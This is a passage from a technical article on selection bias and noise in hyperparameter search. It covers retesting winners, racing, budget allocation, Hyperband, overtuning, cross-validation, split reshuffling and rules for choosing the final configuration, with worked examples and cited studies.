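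Noise can also differ between configurations. For two of the algorithms in *Beyond Success Rates*, the more successful configurations tended to vary more, while for a third they varied less in two environments. If two configurations are equally good on average, the noisier one is more likely to produce the highest score in a large search, so picking the best single run favours unstable configurations.

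### A winner that fell from 0.764 to 0.603

In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction*, Klamt, Nejdl and Tang (2026) retested the winners of a large search. PROTACs are drug molecules that make a cell destroy a chosen protein, and the models predict which of them will work. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers averaged the score over 65 proteins that the model had not seen in training.

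One search ran 2,000 trials over 21 hyperparameters, with one training seed per trial. The top configuration scored 0.764. It averaged only 0.603 when retrained with five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The configurations ranked second to tenth averaged between 0.659 and 0.679, about the same as a simple random forest at 0.668.

Klamt and colleagues attribute the fall of 0.161 to selection. They use an approximation for the expected maximum of $N$ draws with standard deviation $s$:

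$$\sqrt{2 \ln N}\; s \approx 0.167 \quad \text{for } N = 2{,}000 \text{ and } s = 0.043$$

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because 0.043 is the standard deviation of scores across different configurations, not the seed noise. It was calculated from randomly drawn trials after removing the weakest, and in the notation above it estimates $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$. The formula therefore predicts how far the best score should be above an average trial, which equals the expected fall on retesting only if all the configurations are equally good. The researchers found that the type of classifier and the way of encoding the molecule were the largest sources of variation between trials, which suggests that the configurations were not equally good.

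The approximation also overestimates the expected maximum of 2,000 standard normal draws, which is about 3.4, not 3.9. The correct value lowers the prediction to 0.148. The trials were also not independent, because the search concentrated on promising configurations. Klamt and colleagues call the agreement qualitative for this reason.

The winner's five runs give a more direct estimate of the seed noise, 0.012. With that much noise, the best score from 2,000 runs would be inflated by about 0.04 even if every configuration had the same true score. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from only five runs, but even at the upper end of its 95% interval, 0.034, the inflation would be only 0.12. Ordinary seed noise therefore probably explains only part of the fall.

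It also doesn't explain why the winner ended up below all nine runners-up. If the noise is normal and equal for all configurations, a higher observed score still predicts a higher true score. The winner may have had a rare, extremely lucky run, which a normal distribution would not predict. Or the test conditions may have differed, because the search limited each trial to five minutes and stopped weak trials early. Rerunning the winner with new seeds under the search's exact conditions would help to distinguish these explanations.

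Whatever the cause, retesting was worthwhile. It added 50 runs to the original 2,000 and showed that none of the top ten configurations clearly beat the random forest. Among those ten, rank in the search barely predicted rank after retesting (correlation 0.13).

### Retesting a shortlist

Giving every configuration the same number of runs wastes many of them on configurations that are clearly bad. A two-stage search avoids this:

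1. Run many configurations once.
2. Keep the best few as a shortlist.
3. Train each of these several more times with new seeds.
4. Compare their averages over all runs.

With 100 runs, a researcher could try 50 configurations once and then run each of the top ten five more times. For $\tau = 0.5$, the expected true gain is about 1.01 points if $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.82 if $\sigma = 1.0$. The best plans in the table gain 0.92 and 0.70, respectively.

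The winner's six-run average is still inflated, by about 0.17 points in the first case and 0.55 in the second, since it includes the lucky first run and the researcher has picked the highest average. An honest estimate of the winner's score needs new runs after the choice. (Choosing among finalists whose averages are nearly tied is a separate problem.)

The shortlist's length is another arbitrary setting. A shorter list allows more runs for each configuration on it, but is more likely to exclude a good configuration that had an unlucky first run.

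### Racing

Racing makes many small cuts instead of one large one, and bases each on a statistical test. The best-known version, F-Race, works as follows:

1. Run every candidate under the same conditions, such as one data split and seed. When the candidates are settings for a general problem-solving program, each round uses one problem instance.
2. Rank the candidates within that round.
3. After a minimum number of rounds, often five, apply the Friedman test, which checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.
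4. If they do, remove the candidates that are significantly worse than the best.
5. Run the next round with the survivors, and stop when one is left or the budget runs out.

A hard data split lowers every candidate's score but does not change their ranks. Ranks also limit the effect of a very bad run, because it can only place last in its round. The widely used program irace repeats such races, drawing new candidates near the survivors of the previous race.

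The tests give less protection than their 5% significance level suggests. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) points out that the level applies to each test separately and that F-Race has no stated error rate for the whole sequence. The developers of irace describe their tests as only "a selection heuristic". Dropping the tests can be worse. A 2026 multi-objective variant of irace eliminates candidates by comparing average ranks without a test, and its developers traced premature eliminations to marginal differences in those ranks.

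A race can also end without a clear winner. In *The Traveling Salesman Problem with non-convex polygonal neighborhoods* (2026), irace returned five configurations of a route-planning algorithm. All five found the same solution on 31 of 40 test problems, and they differed only on the larger problems. The differences were not significant (Friedman test, $p = 0.69$). The researchers used the configuration that irace had ranked first, which is a sensible way to break a tie but not evidence that it is better. *irace-evo* (2025) warns that irace may miss real differences if the problems it tunes on are too simple or too similar.

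Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaEva*, compared racing with other ways to spend the same evaluation budget. Their candidates were programs written by a language model instead of hyperparameter configurations, but the allocation problem was similar because each program's score was an average over many problem instances. The alternatives were a version of successive halving, which removes a fixed share of the candidates at each step, and fixed plans, which ran every candidate on one instance or on a quarter, half or all of them. On new problems, racing had the best average rank in 8 of 14 settings, successive halving in 3, and one of the fixed plans in the other 3.

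No fixed plan worked on every task. In a bin-packing task, the candidates ranked in the same order on every instance, so one instance was enough. On varied mathematical functions, candidates chosen with a single instance reached a score of only 0.20, while every other plan exceeded 0.33. Racing adjusted the number of instances to each task without prior information about it, averaging 7 per candidate for bin packing and 23 for the functions.

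Two changes to the racing method show how much noise mattered on those functions. Replacing the rank-based test with a t-test made the results about 15% worse. Racing normally reran candidates with new seeds once it had used every instance, and removing these reruns made the results about 21% worse. On the three other tasks, each change altered the results by less than 3%. The experiments used only five seeds per setting, so the large effects are more convincing than the exact order of the methods.

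### Optimal computing budget allocation

Racing gives every survivor the same number of runs. Optimal computing budget allocation, a method from simulation research, instead gives more runs to the candidates that are hardest to tell apart from the leader. Let $b$ be the candidate with the best average so far, $\Delta_i$ the distance of candidate $i$ from it, and $\sigma_i$ the noise of candidate $i$. The numbers of runs $N_i$ should satisfy

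$$N_i \propto \left(\frac{\sigma_i}{\Delta_i}\right)^2 \quad (i \neq b), \qquad N_b = \sigma_b \sqrt{\sum_{i \neq b} \frac{N_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

Suppose four configurations each have seed noise of 0.5 points, and three trail the leader by 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 points. Out of 60 runs, the rule gives 27 to the leader, 26 to the closest rival, 6 to the next and 1 to the last.

Nobody knows the gaps and noise levels in advance, so the procedure estimates them as it goes. In *A Budget-Adaptive Allocation Rule for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation* (2023), every candidate first gets the same small number of runs. The procedure then estimates the averages and noise, calculates the ideal shares, gives one more run to a candidate that has fewer than its share, and repeats. Because the classic rule is optimal only for very large budgets, one version recalculates the shares each time as if the next run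 were the last.

The rule's main weakness is its reliance on early estimates, which can be poor. If the best configuration has two bad runs at the start, its gap looks large, and the rule gives it few more runs to correct the estimate. If those two runs also give nearly identical results, its noise looks small, which reduces its share even more. *Enhanced Global Optimization with Parallel Global and Local Structures* (2022) guards against this by giving every candidate a minimum number of runs before applying the rule.

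The rule also aims to maximize the chance of picking the very best candidate, which is not what most people who tune models need. It therefore uses many runs on near-ties. In the example, it uses 53 of the 60 runs to separate two configurations that differ by 0.2 points. That makes sense for supporting a published claim that one is better, but less so for choosing a model to use.

The right number of repeats also changes during a search. *Adaptive Replication Strategies in Trust-Region-Based Bayesian Optimization of Stochastic Functions* (2025) compares a fixed number of repeats with one that adapts to the noise. The fixed number slowed progress early, when rough scores were good enough, and was too low near the end, when the remaining candidates were close together. On a few test functions, the adaptive method reached its limit of 500 repeats in the last steps.

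### Successive halving and Hyperband

The methods described so far train every run to the end. Successive halving saves time by stopping most runs early. It trains many configurations briefly, keeps the best fraction (often a third, despite the name), trains those for longer, and repeats.

With 27 configurations, one bracket (a complete series of such cuts) looks like this:

1. Train all 27 for one epoch, a single pass through the training data, and keep the best nine.
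2. Train those nine up to three epochs and keep the best three.
3. Train those three up to nine epochs and keep the best one.
4. Train that one up to 27 epochs.

If each run continues from where it stopped, the bracket takes 81 epochs. Training all 27 configurations to the end would take 729.

Noise in the first round can eliminate the best configuration. This example assumes that the true scores after one epoch rank the 27 configurations in their final order and have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If seed noise also has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best configuration misses the top nine about 10% of the time. If the noise is 1.0 points, it misses about 30% of the time. Later rounds don't average this noise away, because a surviving run normally continues with the same seed. To reduce the noise, a researcher could use the growing budget per configuration for repeated runs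 instead of more epochs, running all 27 configurations once, nine of them three times, and so on.

Crossing learning curves cause a different error, which more seeds can't fix. Suppose a configuration with a high learning rate reaches 70% accuracy after one epoch and 83% after 27, while one with a low learning rate reaches 60% and 86%. If at least nine configurations score above 60% after the first epoch, successive halving eliminates the one with the low learning rate, no matter how precisely the scores are measured.

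In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested on real data how crossing learning curves affect successive halving, using the amount of training data instead of epochs as the growing budget. They ran it separately on five learning algorithms whose curves often cross and five whose curves rarely do. It almost always picked the best or second-best algorithm in the group whose curves rarely cross, but did so less often in the other group. The experiment compared different algorithms with default settings, and the researchers chose the groups to be extreme, so we can't infer from it how often crossing spoils an ordinary hyperparameter search.

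The same study found that about 14% of learning curves on 72 datasets were badly behaved, meaning that error rose at some point as the data grew or improvement did not slow down in the usual way. The share ranged from 1.5% for decision trees to 58% for one type of support vector machine, with a simple neural network at 28%. Well-behaved curves can also cross, so early stopping may be unsafe even when the share is low.

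Hyperband addresses the problem by running several brackets that differ in how early they start to eliminate. *HyperMC* (2026) describes the method as treating the training time of each configuration as another thing to decide, along with which configurations to try. For a maximum of 27 epochs and cuts to a third, the standard brackets are:

| Bracket | First round | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
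|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 for 1 epoch | 9 for 3 | 3 for 9 | 1 for 27 |
| 2 | 12 for 3 epochs | 4 for 9 | 1 for 27 | |
| 3 | 6 for 9 epochs | 2 for 27 | | |
| 4 | 4 for 27 epochs | | | |

The last bracket is an ordinary random search with four full-length trials. It can't eliminate a configuration that starts slowly, but its four configurations may not include a good one. Hyperband therefore limits the harm from misleading early scores without removing it. It also doesn't reduce seed noise at full length, where each of the eight finalists has one run and Hyperband selects the one with the highest score.

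Ending Hyperband's brackets early can save some of the budget. *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) adds a stopping rule that uses prior beliefs about which configurations are likely to be good. The rule saved a substantial part of Hyperband's budget on a benchmark of recorded learning curves without hurting the result. The saved time could go to repeated runs of the finalists.

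*AdaEva* increased the number of test instances rather than the length of training, so its results provide little evidence about crossing learning curves. Someone who plans to stop runs early can check the risk on their own problem by training about ten varied configurations to the end and comparing their ranking at each planned cut with their final ranking. If a cut after one epoch would have eliminated the eventual best configuration, the first cut should come later or keep more configurations.

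## Scoring configurations on limited validation data

Retraining a configuration with new seeds doesn't remove the advantage it gets from validation examples that happen to suit it. Suppose two configurations have the same true error rate, and their models disagree on 6% of examples. In a validation set of 200, they disagree on only about 12, and chance decides which model gets more of those right. The difference between their measured error rates has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.06/200} \approx 1.7$ percentage points. With 5,000 validation examples it would be about 0.35 points. A search that tries hundreds of configurations on the smaller set is likely to include some that gain two points or more from the choice of validation examples, and it keeps the configuration that scores best.

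### When the lowest validation error is the wrong choice

Ng (1997) gave an early explanation of the problem in *Preventing “Overfitting” of Cross-Validation data*, arguing that a candidate with a higher validation error can be the better choice. For example, if 10 of 100 validation labels are wrong, a perfect model has a validation error of 10%, and another model can get a lower error only by agreeing with some of the wrong labels. A search over enough candidates will eventually find such a model.

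Ng's algorithm, LOOCVCV, estimates how many candidates one can compare before overfitting the validation data, then picks a candidate whose validation error is somewhat above the lowest. In the one domain where Ng tested it, it consistently beat picking the candidate with the lowest validation error. However, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, note that it can be too cautious when the data contain little noise, and that it suits only random search.

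Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tracked the true error during a hyperparameter search. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each from a known distribution, which let them calculate true errors almost exactly. On each dataset, they used a kernel ridge regression classifier, which predicts a label from an example's similarity to the training examples. An optimizer tuned the classifier's hyperparameters to minimize its cross-validation error. On average, the cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

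The problem gets worse with more hyperparameters. On 13 standard datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared a version of the classifier with one scale setting for all input features to a version with a separate setting for each feature. The simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, and the flexible one on only one. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training examples, the flexible version had the better cross-validation score but a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one, so by the rule that Choi and colleagues applied to optimizers, it would never do worse after a thorough search if the search used true error. With little data, the search uses only a rough estimate of that error, and a thorough search over 14 hyperparameters had far more ways to fit the errors in the estimate than a search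 over two.

The choice of split can also decide which of two methods looks better. On 100 splits of one dataset, a Gaussian process classifier had the lower test error 64 times and a similar method, kernel logistic regression, 36 times. A researcher who used only one split would have had about a one-in-three chance of reporting the opposite of the average result, though the average difference was not statistically significant.

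### Overtuning and related measures

Schneider and colleagues define overtuning as ending a search with an incumbent that has a higher true error than an earlier incumbent of the same search. Let $\lambda^*_t$ be the incumbent after $t$ trials, $V$ its validation error and $T$ its true error, which researchers estimate with a test set that the search never uses. They define four measures:

- Overtuning is the true error of the current incumbent minus the lowest true error of any incumbent so far: $T(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t} T(\lambda^*_{t'})$.
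- Relative overtuning divides that amount by the largest improvement any incumbent made on the first configuration, $T(\lambda^*_1) - \min_{t' \le t} T(\lambda^*_{t'})$.
- Meta-overfitting is the gap between the incumbent's true and validation errors, $T(\lambda^*_t) - V(\lambda^*_t)$.
- Test regret is the incumbent's true error minus the lowest true error among all the configurations tried, including those that never became the incumbent.

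Consider a search with three successive incumbents:

| Incumbent | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Second | 0.180 | 0.170 |
| Third | 0.175 | 0.185 |

The search ends with the third incumbent, although the second has a lower test error. Overtuning is $0.185 - 0.170 = 0.015$. The second incumbent had improved on the first by 0.030, and the search then lost half of that gain, so relative overtuning is $0.015/0.030 = 0.5$. Meta-overfitting is $0.185 - 0.175 = 0.010$. If the search also tried a configuration with a test error of 0.160 that never had the best validation score, test regret is $0.185 - 0.160 = 0.025$.

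Meta-overfitting alone doesn't harm selection. If validation errors are too low by the same amount for every configuration, the search still picks the best one. Overtuning means that the search missed a better configuration, but the search may still have been worthwhile. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, a search of ten trials ends with a true error of 0.22 and overtuning of 0.02. Trying only one configuration avoids overtuning but gives an error of 0.35.

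A relative overtuning of 1 means the search has lost everything it gained, and a higher value means the final configuration is worse than the first one tried. The relative measure can overstate small losses, because even a tiny loss is a large fraction of a tiny possible gain.

### How often searches overtune

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of search records to find out how common overtuning is: FCNet, LCBench, WDTB, TabZilla, TabRepo, PD1 and data from an experiment on reshuffling. All contain validation and test scores for each configuration. Most cover neural networks and tree-based methods on tabular data, while PD1 includes image classifiers and transformers. The searches were random or drew on a fixed grid, and they ranged from about 29 configurations in TabZilla to 62,208 in FCNet.

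About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10%, it was above 1.

These percentages exclude the 38.5% of searches in which no incumbent improved on the first configuration's test score by at least 0.001, because the relative measure is meaningless when divided by a gain close to zero. The severe cases are therefore about 6% of all searches. Some of the excluded searches may also have ended slightly worse than they began, but they had almost no gain to lose.

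Rates of overtuning also differed widely between the collections. FCNet showed almost no overtuning. In TabRepo and the reshuffling data, more than half of the searches overtuned, and more than 15% did so severely. Collections with more searches count for more in the total, so 10% is not a good estimate of the risk for any particular search.

Noise in the test scores probably inflates the figures as well. If two successive incumbents are equally good, the later one will have the worse test score about half the time, and the analysis will count this as overtuning. This can happen even with 5,000 test examples, the number in the reshuffling data. In the example of two models that disagree on 6% of examples, the difference between their scores on a test set of that size has a standard deviation of 0.35 points, more than three times the 0.1-point threshold for counting an improvement.

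### What affects the risk

The reshuffling data come from *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024). The experiment covered every combination of four learning algorithms, three scores, three dataset sizes and four validation methods, on ten datasets with ten repeats each. Without reshuffling, this gives 14,400 random searches, each with 500 trials.

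Schneider and colleagues fitted one statistical model to the odds that a search had overtuned at all and another to the amount of relative overtuning when there was some. Converted into multiples, their main estimates are:

| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Amount when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of a single split | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
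| Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times instead of a single split | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| AUROC instead of accuracy | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |
| Neural network instead of elastic net | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
| XGBoost instead of elastic net | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
| CatBoost instead of elastic net | × 5.0 | × 14.8 |
| HEBO instead of random search | × 1.1 | × 0.74 |
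| SMAC3 instead of random search | × 1.2 | × 0.77 |

The elastic net is a linear model with two penalties on large weights. CatBoost, like XGBoost, is based on decision trees. HEBO and SMAC3 are Bayesian optimization programs. The last two rows come from a separate analysis of 250-trial searches, all of which used AUROC.

More data and more thorough validation make overtuning less frequent and less severe. Searches that used AUROC or log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions, overtuned more often than searches that used accuracy, but less severely. This is probably because accuracy changes in coarse steps. With 100 validation examples, it moves by at least one percentage point at a time, so the incumbent changes rarely and each mistake can be large. AUROC and log loss respond to small changes in the predictions, which allows many small improvements and mistakes.

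Bayesian optimization shows the same pattern, overtuning slightly more often than random search but less severely. Schneider and colleagues suggest that its statistical model may smooth out some of the noise in the scores. In experiments by Nagler and colleagues, both programs also generally found configurations with better test scores than random search did, so their higher odds of overtuning are a poor reason to avoid them.

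CatBoost's very large multiple is probably due in part to the use of a relative measure. The neural network had the highest average test regret, 0.012 above the elastic net's, compared with 0.007 above for CatBoost and 0.004 for XGBoost. CatBoost therefore seems to have had a smaller gain than the neural network and lost a larger share of it.

Longer searches were more likely to overtune, though the effect levelled off. All these estimates assume that each factor has the same effect regardless of the other factors. Schneider and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory and warn that even negligible effects look statistically significant with so much data.

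### Cross-validation

Cawley and Talbot point out that the variance of a score matters at least as much as its bias when choosing between configurations. Cross-validation trains each model on only part of the data, which makes its scores slightly pessimistic. This bias does little harm if it affects all configurations about equally. A score that is correct on average but varies a lot between splits is a worse guide.

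Cross-validation reduces the variance because it uses every example for validation once. Nagler and colleagues calculate that, in large samples, a single split that sets aside 20% of the data has five times the variance of five-fold cross-validation. The average of five random splits of that size has 1.8 times the variance of five-fold cross-validation, because some examples appear in several validation sets and others in none.

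In the 14,400 searches, five-fold cross-validation lowered the final test regret by an average of 0.0058 compared with a single split. Repeating the cross-validation five times, with a new division of the data each time, lowered the regret by 0.0074. Five training runs per configuration therefore gave about four-fifths of the benefit of 25 runs.

These comparisons gave every search 500 configurations, so the searches with cross-validation used five or 25 times as many training runs. They don't show whether someone with 500 runs should try 500 configurations on one split or 100 with five-fold cross-validation. That depends on the same trade-off as repeating runs with new seeds, except that the noise comes from the split instead of from training.

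### Reshuffling the split between trials

Most software scores all configurations on the same split. Nagler and colleagues instead tested drawing a new random split for every configuration, which takes no extra training runs.

To compare just two configurations, it is usually better to use the same split for both, since this cancels much of the noise. But in a search over hundreds, similar configurations tend to make similar errors, so an unlucky split can make a whole group of good configurations look bad at once. If each configuration gets a new split, some of that group will probably get a favourable one, and the search can still find them. Nagler and colleagues describe this as hedging.

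Reshuffling also gives bad configurations more chances to score well by chance. By their calculations, it can help when the good configurations differ little in true error compared with the noise, and when the noise isn't too similar across the search space. If one split shifts all scores up or down together, the ranking is already nearly right, and reshuffling only adds noise. In simulated searches over a single hyperparameter, with 10,000 runs per setting, reshuffling helped and hurt under roughly the conditions the theory predicts.

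Their calculations also show that the effect of reshuffling should depend on the validation method. Two random validation sets that each contain 20% of the data share only a fifth of their examples on average, so reshuffling a single split makes the noise in two configurations' scores much less similar. Cross-validation scores every configuration on every example, so drawing new folds has almost no effect, at least in large samples.

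The experimental results were consistent with this for AUROC. Reshuffling substantially improved the final test score of searches with a single split but had little effect on searches with cross-validation. A single reshuffled split performed about as well as ordinary five-fold cross-validation, with a fifth of the training runs per configuration. HEBO and SMAC3 also benefited, and their lead over random search shrank.

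Reshuffling worked less well with log loss, where it rarely helped and usually hurt on small samples. Schneider and colleagues found that, across all scores and validation methods, reshuffling slightly increased overtuning and had no clear effect on test regret. But for a single split with AUROC, it reduced both the odds and the amount of overtuning by about 23% and lowered test regret by 0.0057.

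In that setting, reshuffling increased meta-overfitting by 0.055. The search found better configurations, but their validation scores were more inflated because each configuration had its own chance of getting an easy split. Someone who reshuffles therefore has even more reason not to report the selected configuration's validation score as its expected performance.

All of this evidence comes from binary classification of tabular data, with between 500 and 5,000 examples for training and validation. Reshuffling looks like a good choice for someone with similar data who uses AUROC and has enough compute for only one split per configuration. There is much less reason to use it with cross-validation or log loss.

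### Stopping early or setting data aside

If a long search eventually makes the true error worse, stopping sooner might help. Makarova and colleagues proposed a rule for Bayesian optimization that stops the search when the largest improvement still plausible under the statistical model falls below the standard deviation of the incumbent's cross-validation error. At that point, any further gain would be hard to distinguish from noise.

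Schneider and colleagues added this rule to HEBO and ran it with five-fold cross-validation and AUROC. It reduced the odds of overtuning at the end of the search by about 42% and the amount of overtuning by about 24%. But the final test score was worse nearly as often as it was better, because the rule prevented a bad late choice in some searches and ended others before they had found a good configuration. Early stopping is therefore more useful for saving computing time than for getting a better model. The rule also depends on an estimate of how much the cross-validation error varies, for which no unbiased estimate exists.

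Another remedy is to search with the ordinary validation set, then pick the final configuration by its score on a separate selection set. This removes the advantage of configurations that overfit the validation set, but it leaves less data for everything else. Schneider and colleagues report that when Lévesque tested the idea on 118 datasets in 2018, it made the final models worse. Reshuffling improved them, and choosing the incumbent by the statistical model's prediction instead of the raw score could help further.

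A less demanding version, used by the program ML-Plan, runs the search on part of the training data and then rescores only the best configurations on all of it. The full training data include the examples used in the search, so the new scores are less independent than scores from a selection set, but no data go unused.

### Nested cross-validation

Better validation leads to a better choice, but the winner's validation score remains too optimistic because of selection inflation. A separate test set solves this if there is enough data. With a small dataset, researchers can use nested cross-validation, which works as follows:

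1. Divide the data into, say, ten parts and set one aside.
2. Run the whole search on the other nine, with its own cross-validation inside them.
3. Train the winning configuration on those nine parts and test it on the tenth.
4. Repeat this for each of the ten parts and average the test scores.

This is why random search over 100 configurations took 5,010 training runs in the earlier example. The ten searches may pick ten different configurations, so the average describes the whole procedure of searching and training. Producing a model for use still requires a final search on all the data.

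A common shortcut is to tune once on all the data and then cross-validate only the winning configuration. Cawley and Talbot compared this with nested cross-validation on 13 datasets. The shortcut gave a lower error estimate on every dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, although the classifier had only two hyperparameters. The largest difference was on a breast cancer dataset, where the shortcut reported 26.3% and nested cross-validation 27.5%. On that dataset, the best and worst of three classifiers tested with nested cross-validation were only 0.2 points apart.

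Such a bias need not cancel out when every method uses the same shortcut. Cawley and Talbot examined another common protocol, which tunes on the first five of many splits and uses the median hyperparameter values for all the rest. It lowered the reported error on the heart disease data by 1.01 points for kernel ridge regression but by only 0.27 for the Gaussian process classifier. When they gave only kernel ridge regression this advantage, it appeared significantly better than the other two classifiers across the 13 datasets, though a proper test found no significant difference. In a further experiment, the shortcut helped most when the tuning score was noisiest, so it can make the method with the least reliable tuning look good.

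### Evidence that overfitting is often mild

Other studies have found much less reason to worry about overfitting. Entrants in Kaggle's machine learning competitions can repeatedly check their models against the same public test set, but a 2019 analysis by Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting there. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), which compares search methods over 200 trials, validation and test results improved together, and no method overfitted enough to need early stopping.

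These findings are consistent with the reanalysis. A close match between validation and test scores mostly rules out large meta-overfitting, but a search can still select the slightly worse of two good configurations. The curves in the 2026 study also summarize whole benchmarks, so they could look smooth even if some searches overtuned badly.

The most direct evidence for language models comes from Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They fine-tuned eight small pretrained models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, on three tasks: judging whether one text follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). They ran 30 random searches for each model, each with new data splits and 30 trials. They then picked the best configuration from each search twice, once by validation accuracy and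 once by test accuracy.

| Task | Examples | Test accuracy gained by picking on the test set (points) | Pairs of models that change order in a new run | Pairs that change order when all models are picked on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,767 | 1.3 to 2.8 | 5.2 of 28 | 2.5 of 28 |
| MRPC | 4,076 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 7.2 of 28 | 3.6 of 28 |
| CoLA | 9,594 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 4.0 of 28 | 2.0 of 28 |

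The gain in test accuracy is the test regret of ordinary validation, measured on a limited test set. It probably overstates the real loss, because the configuration with the best test score was also partly lucky. On CIFAR-10, the researchers checked the configurations selected by validation score and by test score on a separate set of 2,000 images, and the two kinds performed equally well within the noise.

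Repeating the experiment with new splits, seeds and configurations changed the order of the models about twice as much as choosing every model's configuration on the test set did. Averaged over 30 runs, the order for RTE was the same whether configurations were chosen on validation or test data. On each of the other two tasks, only one pair of neighbours swapped places, and the models in each pair were too close to tell apart. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that comparisons are still meaningful if everyone tuned on the test set, but they are not fair if only some did. When only one model was tuned on the test set, it overtook at least one other model in 18 of 40 cases across these tasks and two image benchmarks. The searches were short and random, and the researchers expect that Bayesian optimization or manual tuning could overfit more.

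Tuning a prompt's wording, like tuning hyperparameters, can improve validation accuracy more than test accuracy. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), an automated optimizer revised prompts in 17 runs and raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 on test examples, so about a third of the apparent gain did not carry over. Of the 12 runs that improved validation accuracy, three did worse on the test set, each by a single example, which is well within the noise.

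A stable validation score can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compares validation accuracy with perplexity, a measure of prediction error closely related to log loss, as criteria for when to stop fine-tuning a language model on mathematics problems. Perplexity began to rise while accuracy was still improving, so selecting by perplexity gave an earlier version of the model. That version's test accuracy was 1.3 points below the best available with one fine-tuning method and 2.95 points below with another. More validation data would not have fixed this, because the two scores ranked the models differently.

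## Picking the final configuration and the final trained model

A search often ends with several configurations whose scores differ by less than the noise. Suppose a researcher is choosing the number of hidden units in a small neural network and has retrained five candidates with the same five new seeds. These invented validation accuracies are in percent:

| Hidden units | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
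|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 89.7 | 89.4 | 89.9 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.60 | 0.24 |
| 128 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 90.6 | 90.0 | 90.1 | 90.20 | 0.34 |
| 256 | 90.1 | 90.3 | 90.0 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 90.10 | 0.16 |
| 512 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 89.8 | 90.3 | 90.30 | 0.41 |
| 1,024 | 90.9 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 89.90 | 0.76 |

Five common rules pick four different sizes:

| Rule | Winning value | Choice |
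|---|---|---|
| Highest single score | 90.9 | 1,024 |
| Highest mean | 90.30 | 512 |
| Highest mean minus one standard deviation | 90.10 − 0.16 = 89.94 | 256 |
| Smallest network within one standard error of the best mean | 90.20, against a cutoff of 90.30 − 0.18 = 90.12 | 128 |
| Highest prediction from a curve fitted to the means | 90.26 | 256 |

Picking the highest single score makes sense only if that exact trained network will be used. Another network with 1,024 units would score 89.9 on average, and one of the five networks of that size scored 89.0.

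Someone who will train again and cares about the average result would naturally choose the configuration with the highest mean. But the mean for 512 units is only 0.10 points above the mean for 128 units, which is less than its standard error of 0.18 points ($0.41/\sqrt{5}$).

Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean score suits someone who will train once more and use the result without checking it. If scores are normally distributed, about 84% of runs score above the mean minus one standard deviation. The number of standard deviations to subtract is also arbitrary, and any value below about 0.79 would pick 512 units instead of 256. The standard deviations are also very imprecise because they are estimated from five runs.

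### The one-standard-error rule

Breiman and colleagues used the one-standard-error rule for decision trees in 1984. According to *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022), the rule made the selected trees less unstable and found the simplest tree with about the same error as the best one. It assumes that simplicity is worth a small loss of accuracy and that the candidates can be ranked by simplicity.

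That loss is not always small. In a simulation in *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), the rule selected models half the size of those with the lowest cross-validation error. The paper adds that little is known about the selected models except that they are sparser.

The rule also does not account for the correlation between candidates scored on the same data. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) used cross-validation to decide how many resonances (peaks in how strongly an atomic nucleus reacts) a set of measurements contained. The original rule selected models with far too few resonances. A modified rule, which picks the simplest model that is not clearly worse than the best, came close to the true number.

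Because the networks in the example share seeds, we can account for the correlation. Across the five seeds, the 512-unit network beat the 128-unit network by an average of 0.10 points, with a standard error of 0.09 for the difference. It beat the 256-unit network by 0.20 points, with a standard error of 0.23. The smallest network within one standard error of the 512-unit network therefore has 256 units, not 128.

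*Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) points out that the one-standard-error cutoff is just a convention, as is the 5% significance level, which corresponds to about 1.6 standard errors in a one-sided test.

### Letting the surrogate choose

The statistical model inside Bayesian optimization, often called a surrogate, can also be used to choose the final configuration. In the example, the surrogate is a quadratic curve in the logarithm of the network size. If nothing is assumed about its coefficients in advance and the noise is equal everywhere, the posterior mean is the least-squares curve, which predicts 90.07% for 128 units, 90.26% for 256 and 90.21% for 512.

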